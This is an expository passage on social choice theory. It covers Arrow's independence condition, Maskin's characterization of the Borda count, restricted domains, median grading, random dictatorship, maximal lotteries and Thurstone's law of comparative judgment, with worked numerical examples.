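Ian Little, an economist, objected in 1952 to comparing profiles at all. If people's tastes change, he argued, we may expect the social ordering to change too, but we don't require the two changes to be related in any particular way. His objection fit the earlier approach of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who looked for a social ordering based on a single profile.

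Arrow wanted a rule that a group could adopt in advance, which is a reason to consider many profiles. This supports unrestricted domain, but not independence. The Borda count, for example, produces a ranking for every profile, but these rankings need not resemble one another in any particular way. Amartya Sen, and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, pointed out that the real dispute was about whether the rankings for different profiles should be coordinated. Anyone who thinks they should be has to give a reason, and the arguments from vote splitting and manipulation are attempts to give one.

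Impossibility results remain even without comparisons between profiles. In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem that replace independence with neutrality within a single profile. Neutrality requires the group to rank x and y the same way as z and w if people's preferences over the two pairs have the same pattern in that profile. Samuelson ridiculed this requirement with an example about redistributing chocolate, which has the same structure as the case of Peter and Paul. A follower of Little can reject it on the same grounds, since it ignores who is rich and who is poor.

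### Envy and weak independence

Fleurbaey objects to independence on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The distribution is *envy-free* if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing how each of them ranks the present distribution against the one they would get by swapping baskets.

Now consider taking an apple and an orange from Bob and giving them to Ann. Both always want more fruit for themselves, so Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it. Their other preferences might take either of these forms:

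| | Baskets before the transfer | Baskets after the transfer | Envy-free distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | Both people find them equally good | Both people think Bob's is worse | Before |
| Profile 2 | Both people think Ann's is worse | Both people find them equally good | After |

A rule that favours envy-free distributions rejects the transfer in profile 1 and approves it in profile 2. Arrow's independence forbids this because Ann's and Bob's preferences about the transfer are the same in both profiles. The profiles differ in preferences about swaps that nobody has proposed, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge envy without knowing those preferences. Unlike the case of Peter and Paul, this case conflicts directly with Arrow's independence, because the rule compares the same two distributions each time.

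Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social Choice and Just Institutions*, concludes that Arrow reached his impossibility only by making unreasonable demands. He recommends *weak independence*, which he traces to Hansson and to Elisha Pazner. It allows the group's ranking of two options to depend on how people rank those two and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either one. In profile 1, Ann is indifferent between the original distribution and the swap, but in profile 2 she is not, so the group's verdict on the transfer may change. Fleurbaey describes social welfare functions that satisfy weak independence and Arrow's other conditions.

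Weak independence is most useful where people can have many combinations of goods and are indifferent between some of them. It does not help in an election where voters submit rankings without ties. There are then no indifferences to provide extra information, so weak independence forbids the same reversals as Arrow's condition. The Borda example at the start of the section violates both conditions.

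### Positions as evidence of strength

Maskin's objection applies to elections too. He argues that rankings themselves provide some evidence of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. If a voter ranks z between x and y, the voter's preference between x and y is likely to be stronger than if z ranks above or below them both.

To make this precise, let u(x), u(y) and u(z) measure how much the voter values each alternative, and suppose that an observer has no information that distinguishes the alternatives. Formally, the probability distribution over the three values is *exchangeable*, which means that it stays the same if the labels x, y and z change places. Then the expected size of the gap satisfies

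E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is not between them ].

For example, suppose the three values are 10, 6 and 0, in an unknown order. The gap between x and y is 10 if z is in the middle, 4 if z is at the bottom, and 6 if z is at the top. For any three different values, the gap is largest when z is in the middle. Exchangeability makes each order equally likely, so the average gap is also largest when z is in the middle. The observer can't tell whether the average gap is larger with z at the top or at the bottom without knowing more about the distribution.

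The argument is valid, but it relies on ignorance about the alternatives. Suppose x is a steakhouse and y and z are two branches of the same pizza chain. A diner who ranks them xzy may care very little about which branch the group visits, so z's position between x and y shows almost nothing about how strongly the diner prefers steak. Maskin answers that a society chooses its rule long before it knows what the alternatives will be, so at that time it has no reason to treat them differently. This is a good reason to expect positions to be informative on average, but it is of little help to a group that can see its own case is an exception.

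Strategic voting weakens the evidence further. Voter 1 in the Borda example may put C and D between A and B because of a strong preference for A over B, or merely to help A win, and the ballot is the same either way.

### Maskin's modified independence

Maskin proposes to relax Arrow's condition just enough to let in this evidence. Under *modified independence*, the group's ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles if each person

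- ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
- puts the same number of other alternatives between them in both.

The Borda count satisfies this condition because each voter's contribution to the difference between two candidates' scores depends only on how that voter orders them and how many other candidates that voter places between them. In the Borda example, voter 1 places no candidates between A and B in the original profile and two in the altered one, so the condition allows the group's ranking of A and B to change.

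Plurality voting still violates modified independence. In the Republican example, nobody who changes their ranking puts Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either profile, so the condition requires Kasich and Trump to be in the same order in both profiles, but plurality voting changes their order. A run-off between the two candidates with the most first places also violates the condition. If the second and third groups in the table swap sizes, Kasich comes last in the original profile with 25 per cent and misses the run-off, which Trump wins, but in the altered profile Kasich wins outright.

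Maskin then proves that only one rule satisfies both modified independence and six other conditions, which nearly all familiar rules meet. One of the six is unrestricted domain. Three extend May's conditions for majority rule to more than two alternatives: *anonymity* requires the rule to treat all people alike, *neutrality* requires it to treat all alternatives alike (a weaker requirement than strong neutrality), and *positive responsiveness* requires that when x rises relative to y in people's rankings, this never hurts x and breaks any tie between them in x's favour. *Ranking consistency* requires that if a population divides into groups and the rule gives each group the same ranking without ties, the top alternative in that ranking also comes top for the whole population. *Continuity* requires that if the rule ranks x at least as high as y in a series of profiles that come ever closer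 to a final profile, it also does so in the final profile.

**Maskin's theorem.** A social welfare function satisfies all these conditions and modified independence if and only if it is the Borda count.

A special case shows why. Suppose that a third of the people rank three alternatives xyz, a third yzx and a third zxy. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x produces the same three rankings in the same proportions. So if the rule put x above y, by neutrality and anonymity it would also have to put y above z and, after another renaming, z above x. Because this is a cycle, x cannot be above y. The same argument shows that y cannot be above x, so the two must tie.

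In this profile, two-thirds of the people put x directly above y, and the other third put y above x with z between them. Modified independence preserves the tie if some people switch from xyz to zxy, or the reverse. Positive responsiveness makes x beat y if the combined share of these two rankings rises above two-thirds, and lose if it falls below. The Borda count gives the same results, since each person with one of these rankings gives x one point more than y, and each of the others gives y two points more than x. For profiles with other rankings, Maskin divides the population into parts that are symmetrical enough to produce a tie, and uses ranking consistency and continuity to show that x and y must tie in the whole population.

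The proof assumes that voters form a continuum, so that any share of the population is possible, and that they are never indifferent. Maskin leaves open how far the result extends to finite electorates. He also reports that the theorem fails if any one condition is dropped. For example, Gabriel Gendler gave a rule for three alternatives that satisfies every condition except ranking consistency. Gendler studies the modified condition further in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024).

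The theorem supports the Borda count only to the extent that modified independence is convincing. Majority voting limited to profiles without cycles satisfies all the conditions except unrestricted domain, and several methods that always elect a Condorcet winner satisfy ranking consistency. Someone who thinks a Condorcet winner should always win can therefore treat the theorem as a reason to reject modified independence.

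The claim that the Borda count prevents spoilers also depends on a narrow definition. Maskin treats a candidate who does not stand as one whom everyone ranks last, and counts a candidate as a spoiler only if the result changes when some voters move that candidate to first place. In the original profile of the Borda example, all three voters rank C and D below A and B, so Maskin would treat C and D as not standing, and B wins. When voter 1 moves C and D above B, A wins, although two of the three voters still prefer B to A. C and D have changed the winner, but they are not spoilers in Maskin's sense because no voter ranks either of them first.

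Relaxing independence also has a drawback that Arrow would have noticed, which is that it can bring in comparisons between people. Under the Borda count, one person who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two people who rank y one place above x. This weighs one person's preferences against other people's, although none of Maskin's conditions mentions such comparisons. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that relaxing Arrow's independence in general amounts to allowing some comparisons between people, whether of welfare or of something else. Fleurbaey, by contrast, says his approach needs no comparisons of well-being. The two positions are closer than they look, because a test for envy compares Ann's situation with Bob's but uses each person's own ranking of the baskets and no common scale of welfare.

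Although Baccelli doesn't consider this an objection to relaxing the condition, it raises the question of why a group willing to compare strengths of preference should infer them from rankings instead of asking for them directly. Maskin replies that there is no good way to check the answers. If someone claims to prefer x to y, we can offer them both and see which they take, but no similar test reveals how strongly they prefer it. People also have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they prefer one alternative even when there are only two, whereas nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two.

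## What becomes possible when another of Arrow's conditions is given up

Relaxing independence lets a rule use more of the information in people's rankings. Anyone who wants to keep independence has to relax something else. Few people would give up weak Pareto or non-dictatorship, so the remaining options are to restrict the profiles that a rule must handle or to stop requiring that its result be a ranking. Arrow also assumed that people submit only rankings and that chance plays no part in the outcome, and a group can drop either assumption.

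### Preferences along a line

A group that knows something in advance about its members' tastes needs a rule only for the profiles that can actually occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge:

| Bear | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Papa | hot, warm, cold |
| Mama | cold, warm, hot |
| Baby | warm, hot, cold |

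All three rankings fit a line from cold through warm to hot. Each bear has a favourite point on the line and likes the porridge less as the temperature moves away from that point in either direction. A profile is *single-peaked* if one line fits everybody's ranking in this way. Here warm beats hot, warm beats cold and hot beats cold, each by two votes to one, so majority voting gives the ranking warm, hot, cold.

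The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a ranking if the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The top alternative is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by the positions of their favourites. In the example, the top alternative is Baby.

To see why there can be no cycle, suppose that nobody is indifferent and take three points x, y and z, with y in the middle. Anyone who prefers x to y has a favourite on x's side of y, and so prefers y to z. A majority for x over y is therefore also a majority for x over z, which rules out a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The same argument starting from z rules out the reverse cycle. The median voter's favourite wins because everyone whose favourite is at that point or to its left prefers it to anything on its right, and those people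 are a majority. The same holds with left and right exchanged. Condorcet's profile does not fit any line, because the middle of three points is never anyone's last choice, whereas A, B and C each come last for somebody.

Choosing the median favourite also removes the incentive to lie. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can move the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which makes the result worse for that voter.

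With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority voting from producing a consistent ranking. If one voter ranks the alternatives CAB and the other BCA, both rankings fit the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's remedy, published in 1980, is to add a "phantom" voter whose ranking is fixed in advance and fits the same line. If the phantom's ranking is CBA, majority voting among the three gives CBA. Independence still holds because the phantom's ranking is fixed, and weak Pareto holds because the real voters outnumber the phantom.

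The price is that the rule works only when opinion has this shape, and many natural restrictions do not produce it. Arrow himself noted that if people care only about their own consumption, a rule need handle only selfish preferences. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are dividing a pie and each wants as much of it as possible:

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
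| C | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Ben and Cal vote for B over A, Ann and Ben for A over C, and Ann and Cal for C over B, so the group gets a cycle even though it knows a great deal about its members' preferences. Brandl and Brandt report in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) that Michel Le Breton and John Weymark surveyed economic restrictions of this kind and found them unsatisfactory as a way around Arrow's theorem, except when the alternatives lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked.

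Some political theorists hope that discussion will bring opinions closer to fitting along a common line, by helping people agree on what they disagree about. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes does this. A group that relies on deliberation still needs to decide what to do when it fails.

### Rankings in which ties are not transitive

Arrow's social ordering condition requires both strict preference and indifference to be transitive. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applies to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow answered in 1963 that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to it, whereas in some committee votes the agenda decides the winner. But Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitive strict preference is enough for path independence. Even if its indifference is not transitive,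 a group can divide its options into batches, choose from each batch and then choose among those it has picked, and the way it divides them will not affect the result.

Sen had already found a rule of this kind in 1969 that meets all of Arrow's other conditions. It ranks x above y if everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone prefers it, and otherwise treats the two as level. For the two voters with the rankings CAB and BCA, it puts C above A and makes B level with both. For Ann, Ben and Cal with Condorcet's rankings, it makes all three alternatives level, because there is no pair that all three voters rank the same way. Under this rule, one objector in a town of ten thousand can stop the town from preferring a new bridge to no bridge.

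Allan Gibbard showed, also in 1969, that if only strict preference has to be transitive, every rule that keeps Arrow's other requirements has the same defect in some form. Each such rule has a group of *oligarchs*. Society prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and it never prefers x to y if any oligarch prefers y to x. A dictatorship is the special case with one oligarch. Gibbard called this arrangement a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions.

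The proof reuses the idea of a decisive group. The argument that power over one pair spreads to every pair needs only strict preferences to be transitive, so it still holds. Let G and H be two decisive groups, and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of both G and H | x, y, z |
| Members of G only | z, x, y |
| Members of H only | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, y, x |

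Every member of G prefers x to y, and every member of H prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. Only the people in both groups prefer x to z, so they form a decisive group. (The groups must overlap, because otherwise everyone would prefer z to x and the collective ranking would contradict them.) Since any two decisive groups overlap in a decisive group, a finite population has a smallest decisive group, contained in all the others, whose members are the oligarchs.

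Each oligarch also has a veto. If society could prefer y to x when one oligarch prefers x to y, then by a variant of the spreading argument, everybody except that oligarch would be a decisive group. The overlap between that group and the oligarchs would then be decisive too. This is impossible, because the overlap leaves out one oligarch and the oligarchs are already the smallest decisive group.

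Under Arrow's full condition, some of the oligarchs would prevail without the others, and the group would shrink until only a dictator remained. Allowing ties that are not transitive prevents this, but society must then choose between equality and the ability to decide. If everyone is an oligarch, nobody has special power, but almost every question ends in a tie. A few oligarchs will agree more often, but the rest of the population can never overrule them. Economists have also tried requiring only that strict preferences contain no cycles, but Sen concluded in 1995 that the "arbitrariness of power" still persists in one form or another.

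### Grades

A group can ask people to grade the alternatives instead of ranking them, with grades such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. Grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so "good" need not be twice as good as "poor". Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal still have Condorcet's rankings and give these grades:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | excellent | good | poor |
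| Ben | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Cal | acceptable | terrible | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

*Median grading* ranks the alternatives by the middle grade each receives, so the group's ranking is BAC. With an odd number of people, three or more, and at least two grades, the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It always gives a ranking. If everyone grades x above y, x also has the higher median. Independence now requires the group's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on the grades of those two, which it does. There is also no dictator. Suppose Ann grades A above B, and all the others give A the grade that she gives B, and B the grade that she gives A. The medians then equal the others' grades, so the group ranks B above A.

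One drawback is that the rule can overrule a majority even when there are only two alternatives. Ann and Cal both prefer A to B, but B has the higher median, and would still have it if C were not available. A defender can reply that the majority is lukewarm about A, since Cal finds it merely acceptable. This defence assumes that "acceptable" means roughly the same to everyone.

Suppose Ann has the same opinions but grades more harshly, giving A "good", B "poor" and C "terrible". The median grades become "acceptable" for A and "poor" for both B and C, so A wins and B and C tie. Ann has used the words differently, but every voter's opinion of the alternatives is the same. She also gets her favourite this way, so a voter who expects the others to grade generously has a reason to grade harshly.

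Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed median grading into a voting system called majority judgment, insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades, but the encyclopedia points out that they never define this precisely. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a profile of grades contains no more information than the corresponding rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's holds. Wine judges who trained together, for example, could plausibly share a common language, but this is harder to assume of a national electorate. In a 2012 interview, Arrow said he had come to think that grading offered possibilities his theorem had left out.

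### Numerical utilities

A person can provide still more information by giving each alternative a number, called a utility, that shows how strongly they prefer it to the others. Economists call utilities *cardinal* if the differences between them are meaningful but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Replacing a person's utility u with au + b, where a is positive, then doesn't change what that person wants.

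Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains when a rule uses cardinal utilities but each person's scale can be changed separately. Suppose Ann's utilities for A and B are 10 and 9 in one profile, and 10 and 0 in another. Dividing the second pair by ten and adding nine gives 10 and 9, so if changes of scale make no difference, the two profiles contain the same information about her preference between A and B. Everyone else's utilities for A and B can be matched in the same way, as long as each person ranks A and B in the same order in both profiles. A rule that ignores changes of scale, and that compares A and B using only the utilities of A and B, must therefore rank them by people's orderings alone, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

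Adding up utilities avoids the theorem because it treats one person's unit as equal to another's. This table shows how much depends on that:

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Ben, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | **16** |

Ann prefers A by six points and Ben prefers B by four, so A has the higher total and wins. Doubling Ben's numbers expresses the same preferences in a different unit, but he now prefers B by eight points, so B wins. Defending either result requires saying how Ben's unit compares with Ann's. Adding ten to both of Ben's original numbers would not change the winner, because it raises both totals equally.

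A rule in the spirit of John Rawls's difference principle ranks alternatives by how well off the worst-off person is. This requires comparing people's levels of welfare, which a sum of utilities does not. With the original numbers, the rule chooses B, where the lowest utility is 4, over A, where it is 2. Adding ten to Ben's numbers gives Ann the lower utility in both alternatives, 10 in A and 4 in B, so the rule now chooses A.

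Brandl and Brandt show that Arrow's independence is violated if we rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst alternative to 1 for their best, then add them up. Suppose one person gives x, y and z utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. Then x beats y by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for y rises to 1/2, y wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank x and y as before. Rescaling also doesn't avoid comparing people, because it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to everyone, even if one person is choosing between two lunches and another is choosing whether to keep a home.

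### Random dictatorship

Arrow suggested in 1951 that allowing lotteries between alternatives might resolve the paradox. The simplest such rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. In the earlier election with 21 voters, it would choose A with probability 8/21, B with probability 7/21, C with probability 6/21, and D with probability 0, because no voter ranks D first.

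Voters have no reason to lie under this rule, because a ballot matters only if the draw selects it, and then an honest ballot elects the voter's favourite. Random dictatorships are the only rules that give voters no reason to lie and never select an alternative when there is another that everyone prefers. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), this is a corollary, usually credited to Hugo Sonnenschein, of a theorem that Gibbard published in 1977. The draw can give every voter an equal chance, though it need not, so the result is much less discouraging than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) also arrives at random dictatorship on one of its two domains, for rules whose outcomes are sets of alternatives.

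When individual rankings contain ties, a randomly chosen voter may have several favourites. The usual solution is to draw a random order of voters and let each in turn narrow down the options left by those before. This can produce a lottery that everyone would be willing to replace with another. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that no extension of the rule to rankings with ties keeps all its good properties.

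In 1978, Salvador Barberà and Sonnenschein added randomness to Arrow's own problem by studying rules that turn each profile into a lottery over collective rankings. These rules still satisfy weak Pareto, and the probability that x comes above y depends only on how people rank those two. Barberà and Sonnenschein showed that every group then has a fixed weight, which is the probability that x comes above y when exactly the members of that group prefer x. This weight is the same for every pair. The weights are *subadditive*, so when two separate groups are combined, the weight of the new group is at most the sum of their weights.

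To see why, suppose the members of G rank three alternatives in the order xzy, the members of H rank them yxz, and everyone else ranks them zyx. Exactly the members of G prefer x to y, exactly the members of H prefer y to z, and both groups prefer x to z. Any ranking with x above z must have x above y or y above z. The probability that x is above z therefore cannot exceed the probability that x is above y plus the probability that y is above z.

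Majority voting breaks this limit, because among three voters one alone has no weight and two together have all of it. Suppose that three people count equally and that the lottery never gives a tie. Two people together can have at most twice the weight of the third, and the two weights must add up to 1. Someone who disagrees with both the others must therefore prevail with probability at least 1/3, which is exactly the probability under random dictatorship.

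Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg obtained a related result in 1986 for rules that choose from menus instead of ranking the alternatives. They imposed probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions and added *regularity*, which requires that a new option never raise the probability of choosing an old one. The rules that meet these conditions are essentially random dictatorships, in which voters may have unequal chances of being selected. A fair draw thus replaces Arrow's dictator, but the outcome often goes against a large majority. In the election with 21 voters, the most likely winner is A, which loses to every other candidate one on one.

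### The maximal lottery

Another kind of lottery, the *maximal lottery*, is based on majority votes between pairs of alternatives. It is defined through a game in which two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. The player whose alternative wins the majority vote between the two collects the margin of victory from the other player. A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy for this game, meaning a set of probabilities for naming the alternatives that guarantees a player an average payoff of at least zero. Germain Kreweras described a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed the rule and studied it in detail in 1984.

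Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every alternative y,

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery always exists. For Condorcet's profile the margins are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

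Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The column for A requires c − b ≥ 0, the column for B requires a − c ≥ 0, and the column for C requires b − a ≥ 0. Together these give c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so each alternative has probability 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors, which is the same game.

If there is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats all the others, the maximal lottery chooses it with probability one. In the election with 21 voters, that alternative is C.

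The probabilities can also be shares of something divisible. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates with four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | ABCD |
| 20 | BACD |
| 45 | CADB |
| 10 | DBCA |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B 1/6 each and C 2/3. In a cycle of three, each alternative's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large victory over B raises C's share. Mixing the budgets in these proportions would give education 25 per cent of the money and health 30 per cent, without a random draw. This assumes that delegates judge a mixture by the budgets in it, which fails if, for example, one budget pays for a bridge that would be worthless half-built.

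### Which conditions single out the maximal lottery

The case for the maximal lottery over other rules rests on two consistency conditions. *Population-consistency* requires that any lottery chosen by two separate electorates also be among those their union can choose. *Composition-consistency* concerns variants of an alternative, meaning alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding variants must not change the probabilities of the other alternatives, and the variants' own probabilities must be in the same proportion as if only they were on offer.

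For example, suppose the voters in Condorcet's profile also rank a variant A′, each placing it directly next to A. Ann puts A′ above A, and Ben and Cal put A above A′. The maximal lottery gives A probability 1/3 and A′ probability 0, consistent with choosing A for certain when only those two are available. Random dictatorship gives A′ probability 1/3 and A probability 0, because Ann is the only voter who ranks either of them first. If only A and A′ were available, random dictatorship would choose A with probability 2/3, so it violates composition-consistency.

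Brandl and colleagues prove that the rule that returns all maximal lotteries is the only one to satisfy both conditions, given some technical requirements such as continuity. No rule that selects alternatives without assigning probabilities can satisfy both. The Borda count is population-consistent but mishandles variants. Several methods that always elect a Condorcet winner handle variants well but are not population-consistent. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from shares of an electorate to any finite number of voters, and shows that the theorem requires an unlimited number of possible alternatives. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in 1997 that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

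In their 2017 paper, Brandl and Brandt connect the rule to Arrow's conditions. They let a group compare lotteries and prefer p to q if p has a positive expected majority margin over q. This comparison satisfies Pareto and independence and treats everyone alike. With five or more alternatives, it is the only one that does so under their assumptions about preferences. Arrow's theorem does not rule it out because it need not be transitive. The group cannot rank all lotteries, but it can always choose a best one. In Condorcet's cycle among A, B and C, for example, no lottery beats the equal mixture of the three.

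The theorem also restricts individual preferences. A person must prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better result. Someone who ranks the alternatives ABC then prefers a 51 per cent chance of A and a 49 per cent chance of C to having B for certain, even if A is barely better than B and C is a catastrophe. Such preferences can themselves be cyclic. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people show this pattern, but that does not make it a good guide when the stakes are very uneven. Brandl and Brandt also find that if people instead maximise expected utility, a rule can treat everyone alike and meet Arrow's conditions only when each person divides the alternatives into just two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people find each alternative good.

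### What maximal lotteries cost

Maximal lotteries violate regularity, so Pattanaik and Peleg's result does not rule them out. With Condorcet's voters, the maximal lottery between A and B alone selects A for certain. Adding C raises B's probability from zero to 1/3. Maximal lotteries can also reward a voter for lying, as Gibbard's theorem implies, but not when the voters' true preferences yield a Condorcet winner.

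Small changes in opinion can have large effects. In the election with 21 voters, C beats B by 11 votes to 10. If one voter changes CBDA to BCDA, B becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises from zero to one. Under random dictatorship, the same change moves only 1/21 of the probability. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is equally sensitive when a majority is this narrow. To address this sensitivity, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a version of maximal lotteries that guards against the worst case among several plausible mixtures of voters.

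Many people would also object to settling an important election by chance. Brandl and colleagues accept this but point out that maximal lotteries seldom need to randomise in political elections. They cite a review of 37 empirical studies that found majority cycles possible but probably not widespread. Cycles matter more when there are many alternatives. In one simulation with 15 voters whose preferences depended on distance, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives and 59 per cent with fifty.

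Chance is easier to accept when a group decides often and little depends on each decision, as when colleagues choose where to have lunch. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes a procedure for such cases that needs no calculation. An urn contains balls labelled with the alternatives. A random voter draws two balls and picks the alternative they prefer, which becomes that day's decision. The group then relabels the other ball to match. Occasionally it gives a random ball a random label, so that no alternative disappears for good. Over many rounds, the frequencies of the decisions come close to a maximal lottery. Training an AI system also involves many small comparisons, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using maximal lotteries there.

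## Thurstone's model: choice as a comparison of random utilities

The lotteries in the previous section make a group's choice rule random. In Thurstone's theory, each person's comparison of two things is already random. Thurstone took the problem from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations depend on physical quantities such as weight and brightness.

### The just noticeable difference

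To measure how finely people judge weight, an experimenter can ask them which of two cylinders is heavier. The answers vary from trial to trial, so experimenters often call a difference "just noticeable" if people get the comparison right 75 per cent of the time. According to Weber's law, the just noticeable increase is a constant fraction of the starting weight, so someone who can just tell 110 grams from 100 can just tell 220 from 200. According to Fechner's law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical quantity. Psychologists traditionally treated just noticeable differences as equal steps in sensation and measured the distance between two sensations by counting the steps between them.

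In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone objected that differences people notice equally often need not be equal. People also make more mistakes when an item is hard to judge, such as a handwriting sample in an unfamiliar script. He wanted a method that would also work for qualities with no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled spending many months on the problem before finding his equation, which he also applied to the seriousness of offences.

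### The law of comparative judgment

In Thurstone's model, each item produces an inner response that varies from one occasion to the next, and a person comparing two items chooses the one with the larger response at that moment. Thurstone called this response a "discriminal process" to avoid saying whether it was mental or physiological, and economists would call it a utility.

Let Uᵢ, the response to item i, be normally distributed with mean uᵢ, the item's position on the scale, and standard deviation σᵢ, which Thurstone called its discriminal dispersion. Let ρ be the correlation between the responses to i and j when a person compares them. If the responses are jointly normal, the probability that the person chooses i over j follows in four steps.

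1. The difference Uᵢ − Uⱼ is also normal.
2. Its mean is uᵢ − uⱼ.
3. Its variance is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ.
4. Item i wins when the difference is above zero. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into a standard normal variable, so

P(i beats j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

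Experimenters use the law in reverse, to infer distances from proportions. A proportion of 75 per cent means that the fraction inside Φ is 0.674. If the correlation is zero, the two items are 0.95 apart when both dispersions are 1, and 1.91 apart when both are 2. The second difference is twice as large as the first, but people notice both equally often.

The same reasoning shows that Weber's law can hold without Fechner's. Thurstone imagined six stimuli, each 10 per cent larger than the one before, and let the sensation grow with the square of the magnitude, which violates Fechner's law. He also let the dispersion grow from 20 for the smallest stimulus to about 52 for the largest. People would then judge every neighbouring pair correctly 75 per cent of the time, as Weber's law requires.

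For a single observer, Thurstone regarded the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale, because he spaced the responses to give them that distribution. The definition still has testable consequences. The measured distance between two items should be the same whichever other item serves as the standard.

### Case V and the role of correlation

Thurstone's equation has too many unknowns if every pair of items can have its own correlation, because each new proportion then adds another unknown. Thurstone therefore assumed that the correlation was the same for all pairs. With n items, the unknowns are n positions and n dispersions, less two because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, plus the correlation. There are n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions, one for each pair. At least five items are needed, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns.

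He distinguished five cases. Case I is one observer who judges each pair many times, and Case II is a group whose members each judge it once. Case III adds the assumption that the correlation is zero, and Case IV that the dispersions differ only a little. *Case V* makes all the dispersions equal. Taking the common dispersion as the unit gives

uᵢ − uⱼ = √2 Φ⁻¹(P(i beats j)).

If A beats B with probability 0.76, and B beats C with the same probability, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.92. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rough measurement and warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test.

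A zero correlation is not essential to Case V, which needs only the same correlation for every pair. The size of the correlation affects how often the better item wins. Suppose the gap is 1 and both variances are 1:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability that the better item wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

A judge in a generous mood may think better than usual of both handwriting samples. This raises the correlation between the two responses, and the mood cancels out of their difference because it affects both equally. Thurstone also recognised an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the one beside it look worse. This makes the correlation negative, and at −0.5 the better item would be chosen with probability 0.72.

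Choices alone cannot show how large a common correlation is. A gap of 1 with a correlation of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.84, but so does a gap of 1.41 with no correlation. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that this ambiguity remains in larger menus, where the chooser takes the option with the largest response. A correlation that is the same for every pair can be represented by adding one random quantity to every response, and this never changes which response is largest. Correlations that differ between pairs do affect choices, which matters when some options resemble each other more than others. With a "double exponential" distribution in place of the normal one, the model produces Luce's formula.

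### Random utility models as distributions over rankings

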